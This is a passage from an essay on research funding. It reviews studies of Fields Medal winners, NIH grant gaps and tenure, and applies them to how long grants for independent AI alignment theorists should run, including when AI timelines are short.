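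*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) examines what happened to mathematicians after they won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, which goes every four years to people under 40. It compares 47 medalists with 43 "contenders", highly cited mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not the medal. Luck played a part in who won. According to his *New York Times* obituary, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have received a medal if he had been born about three weeks later.

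Both groups published three or four papers a year until the medal was decided. Afterwards the medalists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were far from the authors' original fields. That share later rose to 25% for the medalists and 10% for the contenders.

Borjas and Doran estimated how much of the fall came from this wandering. After adjusting for differences between individuals, the medal raised the chance that a paper was in an unfamiliar field by about 15 percentage points. At four papers a year, this means 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 more such papers. Each took about 0.2 years longer to prepare, so medalists spent an extra

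0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

of each year learning new subjects. That accounts for about half of the 24% decline. The rest may be leisure, or the other demands of fame.

Some medalists did succeed in new fields. Stephen Smale, who won the medal for work in topology, took up oscillators, a topic physicists study early in their training, and went on to build the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. On average, though, the medalists' later papers were also cited less than the contenders'. The citation counts cover a limited set of journals, including the leading ones in mathematics, so they may understate the medalists' influence in other fields.

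The medal is a poor test of the effect of job security because the contenders were eminent too, and most of them probably had secure posts already. The contenders' output barely changed after they became too old to win, so these mathematicians did not need the hope of a medal to keep working.

### Gaps between grants

The best evidence on who leaves comes from laboratories whose funding arrived late. The R01, NIH's main research grant, usually lasts four or five years. Even a renewed grant can be delayed if Congress passes the budget late or the applicant has to revise the proposal. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) found that about a fifth of renewed grants lapsed for more than 30 days. They used tax records to compare people in laboratories whose grants lapsed with people in laboratories whose money came on time. NIH eventually renewed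 every grant in the study, so it does not compare renewed projects with rejected ones.

In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap raised the chance that someone was no longer working in the United States by three percentage points, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. It was twice as large for graduate students and postdocs, at 6.1 points, but Tham and colleagues found no effect on whether faculty were employed. About half of the people who stopped working in the United States because of a gap had left the country, and most of them published much less afterwards. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had not lapsed.

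In laboratories with more than one R01, gaps had no effect on employment or earnings, presumably because the laboratory head could pay people from another grant. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had moved to a new job by the time the money arrived.

The estimates assume that the two groups would have followed similar paths if all the money had arrived on time. That seems reasonable, since their careers had run in parallel before the grants expired and the laboratories were similar in most respects. The interrupted laboratories had, if anything, published more. But Tham and colleagues probably understate the total harm from insecurity, because people also leave when they fear a gap that never happens. The study also excludes laboratories that lost their grants for good.

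### How far the findings apply to alignment theorists

All these studies compare support that lasts years with longer support or a permanent job. The typical LTFF theory grant lasts six months, whereas the shortest hypothetical grant that Myers and Tham offered was two years and an ordinary R01 lasts four to five. None of these studies measured the effect of going from six months to two years. That step could matter more than going from five years to seven, because a newcomer on a six-month grant may spend half of it onboarding.

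The studies also differ in what a grant pays for. In Myers and Tham's survey, grants covered an average of about $25,000 of a professor's $157,000 salary, so a professor can spread the same money over more years and still live on the rest of the salary. If an independent theorist made the same trade, a six-month grant of $30,000 would become a one-year grant of about $24,300, and they would have to live on less than half as much per month. The survey's estimate of what researchers will give up for a longer grant therefore does not apply to independent theorists.

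For the same reason, an independent theorist is more like a laboratory's postdocs, who lose their income when the grant lapses, than like its head. The finding that funding gaps drive out people without a secure salary therefore probably applies to independent theorists too. It may understate the problem for them, because short grants create many more chances for a gap.

For example, suppose a funder approves every renewal, but one in five arrives late, as at NIH. If each gap drives out 6.1% of people, the loss is about 1.2% per renewal. Over five years, a theorist on six-month grants needs nine renewals, and the chance of leaving because of a gap is

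1 − 0.9878⁹ ≈ 10%.

On yearly grants it is about 5%, and on two-year grants about 2%. These figures are rough because Tham and colleagues measured people who stopped working in the United States, whereas some theorists would leave alignment but keep working, and others would get used to gaps and save for them.

A second grant should also protect theorists, as it did laboratories. A theorist who gets half a stipend from each of two funders, as Vanessa Kosoy did, is less exposed to a late decision than one who relies on a single fund. Splitting the stipend could cost each funder less than a long commitment, although the theorist would have to write twice as many applications.

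The HHMI result is harder to apply to theorists, because some of the HHMI scientists' success may have come from being able to afford more staff and better equipment, which would do little for someone without a laboratory. The Fields Medal is a closer match because, as Borjas and Doran observe, mathematicians don't usually need expensive infrastructure, so the medal changed what they wanted to do more than what they could afford to do. A theorist with long-term security might likewise work on a wider range of subjects and publish less. But the medalists had already proved major theorems, and a newcomer who moves between subjects may never learn one well.

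A longer grant would not make untenured professors bolder, and Myers and Tham suggest this is because their university will judge them on its own schedule. Independent alignment theorists have no tenure to win. For them, the grant renewal is usually the judgement that counts, and a longer grant postpones it. So the finding probably doesn't apply to theorists who want to stay independent. It may apply to those who hope to be hired by a company or an institute, because they still need results to show by the time they apply.

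Tripodi and colleagues found that very few professors stopped publishing after tenure, even though they could no longer easily lose their jobs. This should somewhat reassure funders who worry that long grants encourage idleness. The finding should apply to theorists with several successful years behind them, since tenure also comes after a long trial, but it is weak evidence about someone with six months' experience.

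The biomedical researchers in Tham and colleagues' study generally did not move into better jobs in industry, and many lost income. Because AI pays well, a theorist who can program might earn far more by leaving, so a gap in funding could push out a larger share of people, and fewer might return. But someone with a good job to fall back on can more easily take the risk of working on a hard problem. In that sense, outside pay partly replaces tenure, at least for people whose skills employers want.

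The small size of the field limits all of these comparisons. A shift of two percentage points matters to an agency that funds thousands of researchers, but among the 19 LTFF theory grants it amounts to less than half a grant. Losing a particular person matters much more. If Wentworth had left after his first grant, research on natural abstractions would have lost its central figure, and nobody could have predicted the effect of that from biomedical averages.

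### Long projects when time is short

Many alignment theorists expect powerful AI within years, too soon for new theory to help. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations largely for this reason. The biologists and mathematicians in the studies above could assume a good result would still be useful whenever they finished it.

The effect on long projects is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there is the same chance every year of reaching a deadline after which new results are worthless, and let s be the chance of getting through a year without reaching it. A six-year project pays off only if all six years pass safely. A theorist who does six one-year projects instead can still benefit from the early ones if the deadline comes in the fourth year. For the long project to be the better choice, its result must be worth at least

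(s + s² + s³ + s⁴ + s⁵ + s⁶) / s⁶

times as much as a one-year result. If the theorist is already halfway through, only the remaining three years count.

| Chance of the deadline each year | Chance of finishing a new six-year project in time | One-year results it must be worth at the start | One-year results it must be worth with three years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 53% | 7.9 | 3.3 |
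| 20% | 26% | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 12% | 17.5 | 4.5 |

At 20% a year, a new six-year project must be worth almost twice as much as it would with no deadline, while a project with three years left needs to be worth only about a quarter more. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger reason not to start a long project than to abandon one. A funder who expects short timelines could still sensibly renew an established agenda.

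The calculation is too generous to long projects because it leaves out the time people need to apply a theorem before the deadline. But it also undervalues them by counting an unfinished project as worthless. Wentworth, for example, published the Telephone Theorem two years before natural latents, and others could have used it even if he had stopped there.

A bigger objection is that the one-year projects may be worth very little. If making advanced AI safe depends on a concept that takes six years to find, six small extensions of existing theorems will not replace it. A theorist who believes this might reasonably accept a 26% chance of finishing in time. One who thinks modest results could improve the training of the next few generations of models should choose the short projects.

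None of this means that grants should be short too. Short timelines also weaken the case for trial grants, because a funder has less time to benefit from the talent it finds. In the earlier example, five six-month trials gave a funder about 1.27 years of exceptional work on average, compared with half a year from choosing blindly. With only two years, each person it found could work for at most 18 months after the trial, and the average falls to about 0.95 years. With one year, the trials do no better than choosing blindly.

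Delays also matter more when time is short. If only two years remained, three months of onboarding and a five-month wait for a decision would take up a third of them. A funder who thinks time is that short has good reason to prefer people who already know the subject, and to pay them without a gap until the work is done.
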